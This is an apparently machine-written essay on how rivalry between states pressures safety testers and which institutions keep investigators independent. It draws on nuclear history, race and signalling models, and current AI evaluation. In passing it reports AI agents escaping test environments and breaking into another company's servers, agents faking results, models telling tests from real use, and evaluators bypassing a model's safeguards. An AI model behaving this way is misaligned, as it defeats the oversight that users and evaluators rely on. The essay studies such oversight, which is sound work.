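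## Does rivalry between states increase the pressure?

Macmillan withheld the Windscale report partly to protect an alliance, and Soviet officials could argue that news of the Kyshtym explosion would help American intelligence. But the AEC shelved its 1965 accident study because it feared the coal lobby and public opinion, not a foreign rival. Governments put pressure on safety findings even without a rival, so the question is whether a rival increases it.

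The argument that rivalry increases the pressure has four premises: rival governments believe that being first with a technology matters; a finding of danger slows whoever heeds it; the state can influence the finding; and the state gains more by influencing it than it loses by acting without knowing the danger. The more a government cares about being first, the more it gains from a reassuring result, so stronger rivalry should bring more pressure.

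### What the argument needs

Leaders talk as if being first were decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". But leads often don't last. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years. A government that expected to lose its lead would have less reason to hide a danger to protect that lead. However, the pressure depends on what leaders believe, and they may believe on poor evidence that a lead will last. The pressure also depends on how close the rivals are. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a race would have been futile for them because everyone knew how far behind they were.

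Heeding a warning usually takes time, but how much varies widely. The imaginary reactor needed two years of redesign, while Z.ai held back its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. A warning can even save time if engineers get it before they build twenty copies of a bad design. Rivalry should therefore matter most for faults that engineers discover late and cannot easily fix, such as the design flaw in Chernobyl's control rods.

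Rivalry between states works against the pressure to some extent, because a state cannot put pressure on its rival's laboratories, and the rival has a motive to look for the danger and announce it. American agencies did so, correctly, over the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. This check is weak because people discount what an enemy says and the rival often cannot reach the evidence.

The claim that the state gains on balance is the most doubtful, because a government that pressures its testers may no longer know how safe its own technology is. It could keep the true results secret and publish more favorable ones. Soviet officials did something like this with their reactors, and the operators were never told the true results. This approach also relies on testers to report bad results in secret, even though they know their superiors want good ones.

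### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses its level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

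A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions of *s*, the follower must cut its own to just below *s* − Δ to overtake, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its precautions at that level, or at 1 if that is smaller. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes precautions of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

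Averaging over all the skills that two teams might have, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, *e* = 1 | μ = 2, *e* = 1 | μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The race is safer when skill counts for more (the second column of figures) or the teams dislike each other less (the third). It is safest when no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, because a team would then be giving up safety without knowing whether it needs to. When teams know their rival's skill as well as their own, the risk rises from 33 to 42 per cent in one case but falls from 56 to 42 in another. Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result as more information meaning more danger, but they acknowledge later in the paper that this is not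 always true of information about rivals. Adding competitors raises the risk more consistently when everyone's skill is known. With five teams instead of two, the 42 per cent in the middle column becomes 67.

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a state that leads by *d* after subtracting precautions wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>), where *m* measures how decisive small leads are. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and if *m* is 50, more than 99 per cent. They find that knowing a rival's progress is more dangerous than not knowing it only when small leads are decisive, which in their main example means an *m* above about 6. When luck matters more, two closely matched states gain little by cutting precautions, and states that discover a wide gap between them are under less pressure to do so.

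They also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is complete, states that know neither their own skill nor their rival's take half the precautions they would take if only the winner's precautions mattered. Each state loses just as much speed by being cautious but controls only half the risk.

The historical examples fit the model unevenly. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed him. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. According to the model, a state that knows it is so far ahead should relax, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The atomic bomb is a better example of a race affecting precautions. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear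 explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, and the bomb test went ahead although some of them were still worried. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so the race with Germany cannot explain the final decision to go ahead.

Neither model includes anyone who tests the technology and reports to others, and each team knows how risky its own choice is. The models therefore explain why a racing government would accept more danger, which it could do openly. It has a reason to distort a safety finding only if someone else, such as a parliament or an ally, could use the finding to slow it down. A disaster also harms everyone in these models, so a government that finds a danger in a design both sides use benefits if its rival learns about it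 and takes more care.

### A tester who wants to reassure

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants something slightly different. The adviser can represent a safety tester.

Suppose a government tester learns how safe a reactor is on a scale from 0 to 1, where every value was equally likely beforehand. The public hears the tester's report and decides how much to rely on the reactor, also from 0 to 1. People want their reliance to match the true safety, and their loss is the square of the error. State pressure makes the tester want the public's reliance to exceed the true safety by an amount *b*, and the tester's loss is the square of the distance from that higher target.

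If people believed exact figures, the tester would add *b* to each one. People would learn to subtract it, the tester would add more, and the figures would become meaningless. Broad grades such as "dangerous", "doubtful" and "safe" can remain informative if they are far enough apart that exaggerating by a whole grade would shift people's beliefs further than the tester wants.

Call the boundaries between grades *a*(1), *a*(2) and so on, with *a*(0) = 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. People who hear a grade know only that the truth lies between two boundaries, so they act on the midpoint. A tester whose result falls exactly on the boundary *a*(*i*) must find the grades on either side equally good, or results near the boundary would move into the more attractive grade. The tester's target, *a*(*i*) + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

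*a*(*i*) + *b* = ½ [ (*a*(*i*−1) + *a*(*i*))/2 + (*a*(*i*) + *a*(*i*+1))/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*a*(*i*+1) = 2*a*(*i*) − *a*(*i*−1) + 4*b*

Each grade is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*.

If *b* = 0.05, each grade is 0.2 wider than the last. Even this mild pressure leaves at most three distinguishable grades, because with four the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale. If the lowest of three grades has width *w*, then *w* + (*w* + 0.2) + (*w* + 0.4) = 1, so *w* is 0.133 and the boundaries lie at 0.133 and 0.467. The lowest grade is fairly precise, but the highest covers more than half the scale, so a reactor that barely reaches the middle gets the same report as a nearly perfect one. At *b* = 0.25, each grade would have to be wider than the last by the whole scale, so only one grade is possible and the report conveys no information.

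Pressure therefore does most damage to the reassuring results that the state wanted, and it leaves the state worse off by its own standards. With three grades, the public's average loss is about 0.016. The state, if it shares the tester's target, loses that plus *b*², or about 0.018. If people could trust an exact report, the state would lose only *b*² = 0.0025, about a seventh as much. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024) shows that, for losses of this kind, both sides prefer the more informative reports. The state cannot get them by promising to be honest, since it would still gain by exaggerating any report that people believed. It would have to give up its influence over the tester beforehand, in a way that people can see.

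When a government rewards alarm, as the United States did with yellow rain, the same reasoning makes an alarming report weak evidence of danger. A warning from the accused state's own scientists would be stronger evidence.

The effect of rivalry depends on how it changes *b*, which measures how far the state's wishes differ from those of its audience. A government that fears losing a race may want people to accept a less safe reactor. If the public fears losing just as much, it may also be willing to accept that reactor, so *b* need not grow. Rivalry should do the most harm where the government cares about the race but its audience, such as the families living beside the plant, cares mainly about the danger.

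### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that people know how much pressure the tester is under. If they think *b* is zero when it is 0.05, they will accept an exaggerated figure, and the state gets what it wants until they find out. This describes the early nuclear programmes better than the grades do, because officials in those programmes hid the pressure. A state has a selfish reason to bind itself mainly when people suspect the pressure or soon will.

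The tester in the example also knows the true level of safety, can lie without penalty and never has to show evidence. Real testers can publish data. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models like Sobel and Crawford's from ones in which people can hide evidence but cannot fake it. If outsiders know that a test took place and that a good result would be easy to prove, they can take silence as a bad sign. They cannot do this if they do not know about the test, and the White House has not said which AI models the government has agreed to examine.

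A second tester helps if the two testers have different biases and cannot coordinate their reports, because the reports can then be compared. Wolitzky also gives an example in which a biased adviser can still make honest comparisons. A seller who wants to sell either of two goods, and does not care which, can truthfully say which is better. Similarly, a ministry that wants a reactor built but has no preferred design might be a poor guide to whether reactors are safe but a good guide to which design is safer. This reasoning does not apply when the American AI testing centre compares American and Chinese models, because the government favours the American ones.

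When *b* = 0.05, the tester's reports can distinguish at most three grades, and they may convey less. If everyone expects the reports to be meaningless, the tester has no reason to make them meaningful, and the public has no reason to listen.

### Dropping the safeguards to win

A government can also respond to a rival by requiring fewer tests. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should put off AI safety rules until it has won the race. He is writing about regulation in general, but many of the rules at stake require safety tests that may not take place otherwise.

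Abiri says the idea depends on leads that last, rules that cause serious delay, and a security gain greater than the new dangers. As evidence that leads don't last, he cites Chatbot Arena, a public ranking on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But a gap remained in May 2026, when the American testing centre judged DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind. That still supports his point that leads last months rather than decades, but a government might think eight months long enough to break into a rival's networks or speed up its own research.

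Abiri's evidence on delay is more mixed. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. The reform made drug companies pay fees for reviews, so the example shows that well-funded reviewers can work faster, but it doesn't show that testing causes no delay. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing American banking rules that added more than $50 billion a year to costs. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment, although later Chinese models often passed within weeks.

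The Baidu case counts against a common argument for dropping American rules. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies with no consideration of whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." But China had required security assessments of public AI services since August 2023. Chinese regulators had eased their draft rules that year, dropping a general licensing requirement, and Abiri reports that scholars see fear of falling behind as one reason. The race may therefore influence each country's rules, but neither government can safely assume the other has none.

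Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race with China has helped AI developers set vague safety standards for military systems, when elected bodies should decide how much risk to accept. Engineers usually set a limit first and then test against it. For example, one standard allows a protective system at the highest level to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have instead promised that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be, so it is hard to show that a model has failed to meet the standard.

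American engineers developed numerical risk limits during the nuclear arms race, so rivalry evidently does not make strict standards impossible. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should never expose anyone to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. But the Atomic Energy Commission kept its worst-case estimates from Congress while Congress was deciding who would pay for an accident, so it is too generous to describe Cold War limits as the product of broad democratic debate.

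Khlaaf and Myers West are also too quick to call tests of dangerous abilities speculative, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers in July 2026. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about context is stronger. A model's score on general puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can safely help choose military targets, and a government eager to field the model could present the score as strong evidence.

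### The less careful rival

The opposing view is that slowing down is dangerous when the rival is less careful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Senate in 2023 that AI would pose grave threats to national security within a few years, but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. Vice President Vance and Senator Ted Cruz have also argued that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead.

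When two countries are racing, extra caution by the more careful one could raise the overall risk of disaster. Suppose the careful country has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and its rival 20 per cent. If the careful country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 per cent. More testing might lower its own risk to 4 per cent but also lower its chance of winning to 50 per cent. The overall risk would then be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 per cent.

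But a country has to estimate those 5 and 20 per cent figures, and if it pressures its testers, it cannot know that it is the more careful one. If its own risk is really 25 per cent, winning makes a disaster more likely. Both governments probably believe they are the more careful, and at least one must be wrong. The argument can justify moving fast, and it may justify keeping some findings from the rival, but it also means a government has more need for honest findings about its own technology.

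It can also fail if the rival sees the careful country cutting tests and cuts its own in response, because the 20 per cent then rises too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology races, finds that a lagging state avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A government that assumes every rival is reckless may help to start a race it wanted to avoid.

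### Companies and the nuclear comparison

Some of the nuclear experience with secrecy probably applies to AI. Hatz describes Ord's work on how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's tight security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because even with security like the Manhattan Project's, their ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Secrecy can therefore keep findings from the public without stopping a rival. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations.

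The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weaker on who controls the findings. The AEC and its contractors employed most of the engineers who understood reactor accidents. Today AI companies employ most of the people who know their models best, and run the first tests themselves. A government that wants a reassuring result usually has to work through a company, using contracts, export orders or access to officials. The company may want the same result for its own reasons, and when it does, the government's review adds little protection. Later reviewers can't restore details the company left out.

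Rivalry also gives companies an argument to use with governments. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that American states' AI laws could weaken national security. The warning may have been sincere, and OpenAI later asked for a stronger federal testing centre. But some of the pressure on AI findings may start with the firms being tested, whereas in the early bomb programmes the state was developing the weapons for its own use.

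The race models fit AI only in part. Developers release models and publish scores, so rivals know roughly how close they are, and on some measures they are very close. This would be dangerous if small leads decided everything, but AI has many uses and no agreed finish line. Most scholars Hatz reviewed do not think AI competition as a whole is an arms race, though military uses might produce one. Closely matched companies may cut tests to release a product first, even if no country can win outright.

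Khlaaf and Myers West warn that a company may keep a model's development confidential while the armed forces classify how they use it. The AEC's draft accident study became public through the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act covers federal agencies, not private companies. An AI company could therefore keep secret an equally alarming study that it never gave to the government.

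## What independence requires and which arrangements have kept it

Investigators are independent when they can choose questions, get access, reach conclusions and publish them without the consent of those who gain or lose by the result. Most investigators are only partly independent. The Brookhaven scientists who updated the Atomic Energy Commission's accident study in 1965 knew their subject and had the data they needed, but they could not publish without the Commission's consent, and outsiders waited eight years to see their figures.

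### Seven parts

It helps to divide independence into seven parts, because a government can take away one and leave the others alone.

| Part | Question to ask | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Who decides what to test? | AEC managers put breeder reactors ahead of emergency cooling |
| Money | Who can cut the budget, and how fast? | Mancuso lost the Hanford contract |
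| Appointment and dismissal | Who picks and removes the head? | Lysenko took over Vavilov's institute |
| Access | Who can refuse data, samples or entry? | China kept the Wuhan laboratories' records from WHO's experts |
| Right to publish | Who can stop or edit the report? | Brookhaven's damage estimates stayed secret until 1973 |
| Protection of staff | What can happen to the people who did the work? | Tamplin lost eleven of his twelve staff |
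| A second investigator | Can someone under different control repeat the work? | Only Soviet engineers could test the Chernobyl type of reactor |

Investigators need both access to evidence and the right to publish, because either achieves little without the other. WHO's experts could publish whatever they concluded about Covid-19, but without the laboratories' records they could not reach a firm conclusion about a laboratory accident. The American team that re-interviewed yellow rain witnesses in Thailand had good access but no right to publish, so it reported its doubts only in a cable.

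A warning reaches the public only if all of the first six parts hold. If each holds nine times in ten, that happens 53 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>6</sup>). A second investigator with the same odds raises the chance to 78 per cent, provided that nothing can disable both. But if every investigator needs the same company's permission, and the company refuses half the time, the chance cannot rise above 50 per cent however many investigators there are.

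### Academies

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to advise the government on request. Its members elect new members for life, so officials cannot appoint or dismiss them. An academy committee could therefore tell the government in 1972 that the federal radiation guide was needlessly high, after Livermore had broken up Tamplin's group for arguing the same thing.

The academy is vulnerable because federal agencies commission and pay for many of its studies one at a time. In 1966 an academy committee told the AEC that none of its main radioactive waste sites had suitable geology for permanent disposal. The AEC said the committee had gone beyond its task and did not publish the report. It came out only in 1970, after a senator from Idaho, home to one of the sites, asked for it. A 1997 law bars agencies from using an academy committee's advice unless the academy has publicly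 named the members and released the final report, or a shortened version if parts are secret. But the law does not protect a study that an agency stops before there is a final report. In August 2017 the Interior Department, citing a review of its spending, told the academy to stop a study, already under way, of the health of people living near surface coal mines in Appalachia.

The Soviet academy had far less freedom but kept its secret ballot. In June 1964 the party expected it to elect Nikolai Nuzhdin, an ally of Lysenko. Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spoke against Nuzhdin, and the members rejected him by a large majority. Khrushchev was furious and threatened to break up the academy, but he fell from power four months later. The secret ballot let scientists refuse to endorse a doctrine without being identified, though it could not restore Soviet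 genetics.

### A committee of states

After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 dropped fallout on islanders and a Japanese fishing crew, governments argued over how dangerous fallout was. In December 1955 the United Nations set up its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). Its members are states, originally 15 and now 31, which send scientists to represent them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the only nuclear powers at the time, were among the original members, so each helped to judge the harm from its own weapons.

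American officials supported the committee partly because they hoped a technical study would draw attention away from demands for a test ban, while the Soviet member wanted the committee's first report, in 1958, to call for one. The majority refused to include the Soviet demand. But the report also said that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause harmful genetic effects, a finding that a country testing bombs would have been unlikely to publish by choice. Neither rival could write the report alone, and each had scientists present who would notice if the other distorted the evidence.

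The committee also had an advantage that had little to do with its rules, because fallout from large tests came down everywhere and laboratories in dozens of countries could measure strontium in their own milk. The 1957 explosion at Kyshtym contaminated only Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union sat on the committee for more than thirty years without disclosing it. The committee had no power to inspect anything. Although such a body can stop one state from misreading shared evidence, it can't make a state disclose evidence that no one else has.

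### Investigators who may not assign blame

Under international aviation rules, countries investigate air crashes to prevent future ones, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots and mechanics are more willing to describe a mistake to someone who isn't trying to convict them. The rules also let the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, take part in the inquiry, so several governments with different interests see the same wreckage.

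The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, began in 1967 inside the Transportation Department, which also regulates and promotes air travel. Congress passed a law in 1974 to move it out, the same year it divided the Atomic Energy Commission. The board cannot make rules or fine anyone. Its five members serve fixed terms, no more than three may come from one party, and litigants may not use its reports as evidence in damages suits. The law requires it to investigate airline crashes, so an inquiry does not depend on a cabinet secretary's decision.

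This system also lets investigators use the developers' knowledge while staying independent, which answers the objection that only the developers understand their technology. Engineers from the manufacturer and the airline help the board establish the facts, such as whether a bolt cracked. The board excludes them when it analyses the cause, because it does not need their opinion on who was at fault. It can also check what they say against the wreckage and the flight recorders.

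Independent air accident investigation has sometimes failed, mostly where a state controlled the evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders that autumn, but the government hid them, and the UN's aviation agency had to report that year without them. The agency could not determine how the airliner had gone off course until 1993, after Russia handed the recorders over. The crew had left the autopilot following a fixed compass heading and had not noticed. As of 2025, China had still not published a final report on a domestic crash that killed 132 people in March 2022. Fixed terms also protect members of the American board less than they appear to, since President Trump removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

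The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst of these, with the freedom to run the models involved and examine their training data. At present, the company decides whether there will be an outside inquiry.

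### Secret evidence, public summary

When some evidence has to stay secret, a government can still give outsiders security clearances, show them everything and let them publish a summary. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons. That December they reported publicly that, for some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than officials had believed. They pointed to a submarine missile whose warheads contained ordinary high explosive, close to the rocket fuel, instead of a type much harder to set off. Readers learned which weapon worried the panel and why, but not how to build or sabotage it. The Navy was entitled to keep the warhead in service and did so, but anyone could now ask it to explain why.

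The panel was more independent because it worked for Congress, not for the departments that owned the weapons, and because its members' careers did not depend on the answer. JASON, a group of cleared academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, also has members with independent careers, but it works for the departments rather than for Congress. In 2006 it reported that the plutonium cores of most American warheads would last at least a century, which weakened the case for a large new factory, and the government released a summary of the report. In 2019 the Pentagon let its contract with JASON lapse, and the group survived because the nuclear weapons agency took the contract over.

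Readers of such a summary must trust that officials did not cut too much. Reviewers can reduce this reliance on trust by agreeing beforehand which kinds of detail officials may remove, and by stating publicly whether the cuts change the conclusion. The United States could use this method for the classified AI benchmarks that President Trump ordered in June 2026. A panel with security clearances, appointed by Congress, could see the test questions and scores and report whether the government's public account of them is fair.

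### Expert panels on AI

AI's nearest equivalent to UNSCEAR is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international bodies, including China, Britain, India and the European Union, nominated people to an advisory panel. The United States is not among them. According to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, Bengio confirmed that the United States backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second but declined to sign it.

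The report came out anyway, so the country with the most at stake had no veto. According to the British government's page *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, the writers had "full discretion" over the content and must, under their procedures, acknowledge where experts disagree and why. The report therefore does well on publication and choice of questions. Its administrative staff come from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and from UK AISI, which belongs to a British ministry. That gives the British government some practical influence, though there is no sign that it has used it.

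Bengio and colleagues review existing research and cannot require a company or a state to give them access. If a testing centre publishes only the findings that suit it, even a fair review of the literature will reproduce the bias. Bengio and colleagues also report that tests before release have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its own AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (UNRIC, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, objecting that the expert nominated by Russia helped to run a leading state-owned bank. Members serve in a personal capacity, but that is hard to rely on if a government can end a member's career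 at home. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel also reviews existing research, and Bengio is one of its two chairs, so it is less of a second opinion than it might seem.

### Evaluators who need permission

Non-profit evaluators can test the models themselves. METR, the best known, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies let it use their models extensively for free. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI office. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. No single government or company could close METR by cutting a budget,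 a protection that Tamplin and Mancuso lacked.

Its access is much less secure. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate. In a letter to OpenAI, the Texas congressman Casar (2026) complained that the investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all the models' output, and could look only at 26 June to 13 July. Agents had first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May. Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing *The New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week, which does not match Casar's dates. Either way, the investigators could not examine much of what happened. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website, which they could read without permission because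 it was public.

Evaluators can also get access too early to test the version that is released. In April 2026 UK AISI took six hours to find a general way past the safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only the company's word for the safeguards in the released model.

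Companies have since offered evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

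Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some information private: it could help malicious people, and some of it is commercially sensitive. The second reason is weak when the information bears on a danger to the public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts information into six levels and refers to unreleased models by codename. METR can clearly keep secrets, but the harder problem is who decides what information is secret.

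Companies made these promises partly under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact of September 2026 in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the pact. A company can therefore withdraw access, and a government that disliked METR's findings could press the company that gives METR access instead of METR itself. The Commerce Department's ninety-minute order to Anthropic in June showed how quickly the government can press a company.

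Private funders have aims too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the same funders and staff through many of the organisations. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and then for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Donors who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe may prefer to fund people who expect to find danger, much as Washington rewarded those who found yellow rain. This worry is fair, but the donors have not hidden their views, which makes it easier for readers to allow for any bias.

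The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independence. Bak-Coleman's more serious objection, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), is that the standard's employment check overlooks pending job offers and that the standard cannot deal with evaluators who soften a report in the hope that the company will invite them back. Nobody has shown that evaluators have done this. But half the researchers Kempner surveyed cut words from their proposals even though NIH had not withdrawn anyone's grant, and an evaluator who needs the same four or five companies every year has a similar reason to be careful.

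### Audits required by law

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit whether they follow their published safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. A summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to state officials, according to the software supplier Carahsoft.

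The law guarantees both access for auditors and publication, which METR has only by agreement. It also means that a private party holds the finding first, and then a state government does. Federal officials would struggle to classify it there, because the ordinary classification rules cover only information under federal control. Congress could still override the state law.

The audit has two weaknesses. First, the auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer that promises only easy tests can pass by running them. Second, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to Carahsoft's summary, auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a kind of financial interest.

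The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit so that no company could pick a lenient one.

Good evidence for this design comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, auditors were randomly assigned, were paid from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things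 together, so random assignment may not explain the whole effect. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI model.

A clearinghouse would protect auditors from companies better than it would protect them from the government. The Federation acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, including *Slaughter*, a case about President Trump's removal of a trade commissioner. A president who could dismiss the head of the clearinghouse could influence which auditors it accredits. Congress could spread the risk by letting an academy or several states accredit auditors as well. Joining would also be voluntary, so companies with the most to hide could decline to join.

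Neither design helps if company staff conceal a result from the auditor, so protecting employees who speak up matters too. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and summarise the reports for directors every quarter, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. These laws apply to companies. An employee of a federal testing office can take a classified finding to an inspector general or to Congress, but risks prison by taking it to a newspaper.

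### Sharing safety work with a rival

A second investigator is hardest to silence if another state employs it. Rival states have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to check that they could verify a treaty.

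Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which AI safety work rivals could share in this way. They assess four areas of research for four risks: joint work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or let someone sabotage a shared system.

Rival states can cooperate fairly safely on verification, which means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Two states can develop the method together without either learning how to build a better model, although inspectors in a data centre might see its security systems. A rival could also plant a hidden flaw that let it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Shared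 protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also fairly safe because they mostly record what both sides know. The danger is political, since states often use standards bodies to favour their own firms.

Shared infrastructure is riskier, because computers that run safety experiments can also train AI for weapons. Joint evaluations are riskier too. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers must draw out its full abilities, and the techniques for doing so are useful in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Tests of hacking could also reveal what a country knows about attacking networks. Tests for false or biased content carry less risk.

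This ordering serves security better than independence, because the safest work to share confirms what somebody has already disclosed. A second opinion would be most valuable on whether a rival's unreleased model can build weapons or escape control, which neither side wants the other to examine. Verification could still let a state prove that a published test result came from the model it named and that nobody had altered the score. For released models, open weights already let a second investigator run tests without any agreement, as testers in three countries did with GLM-5.3.

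### Experts who answer to nobody

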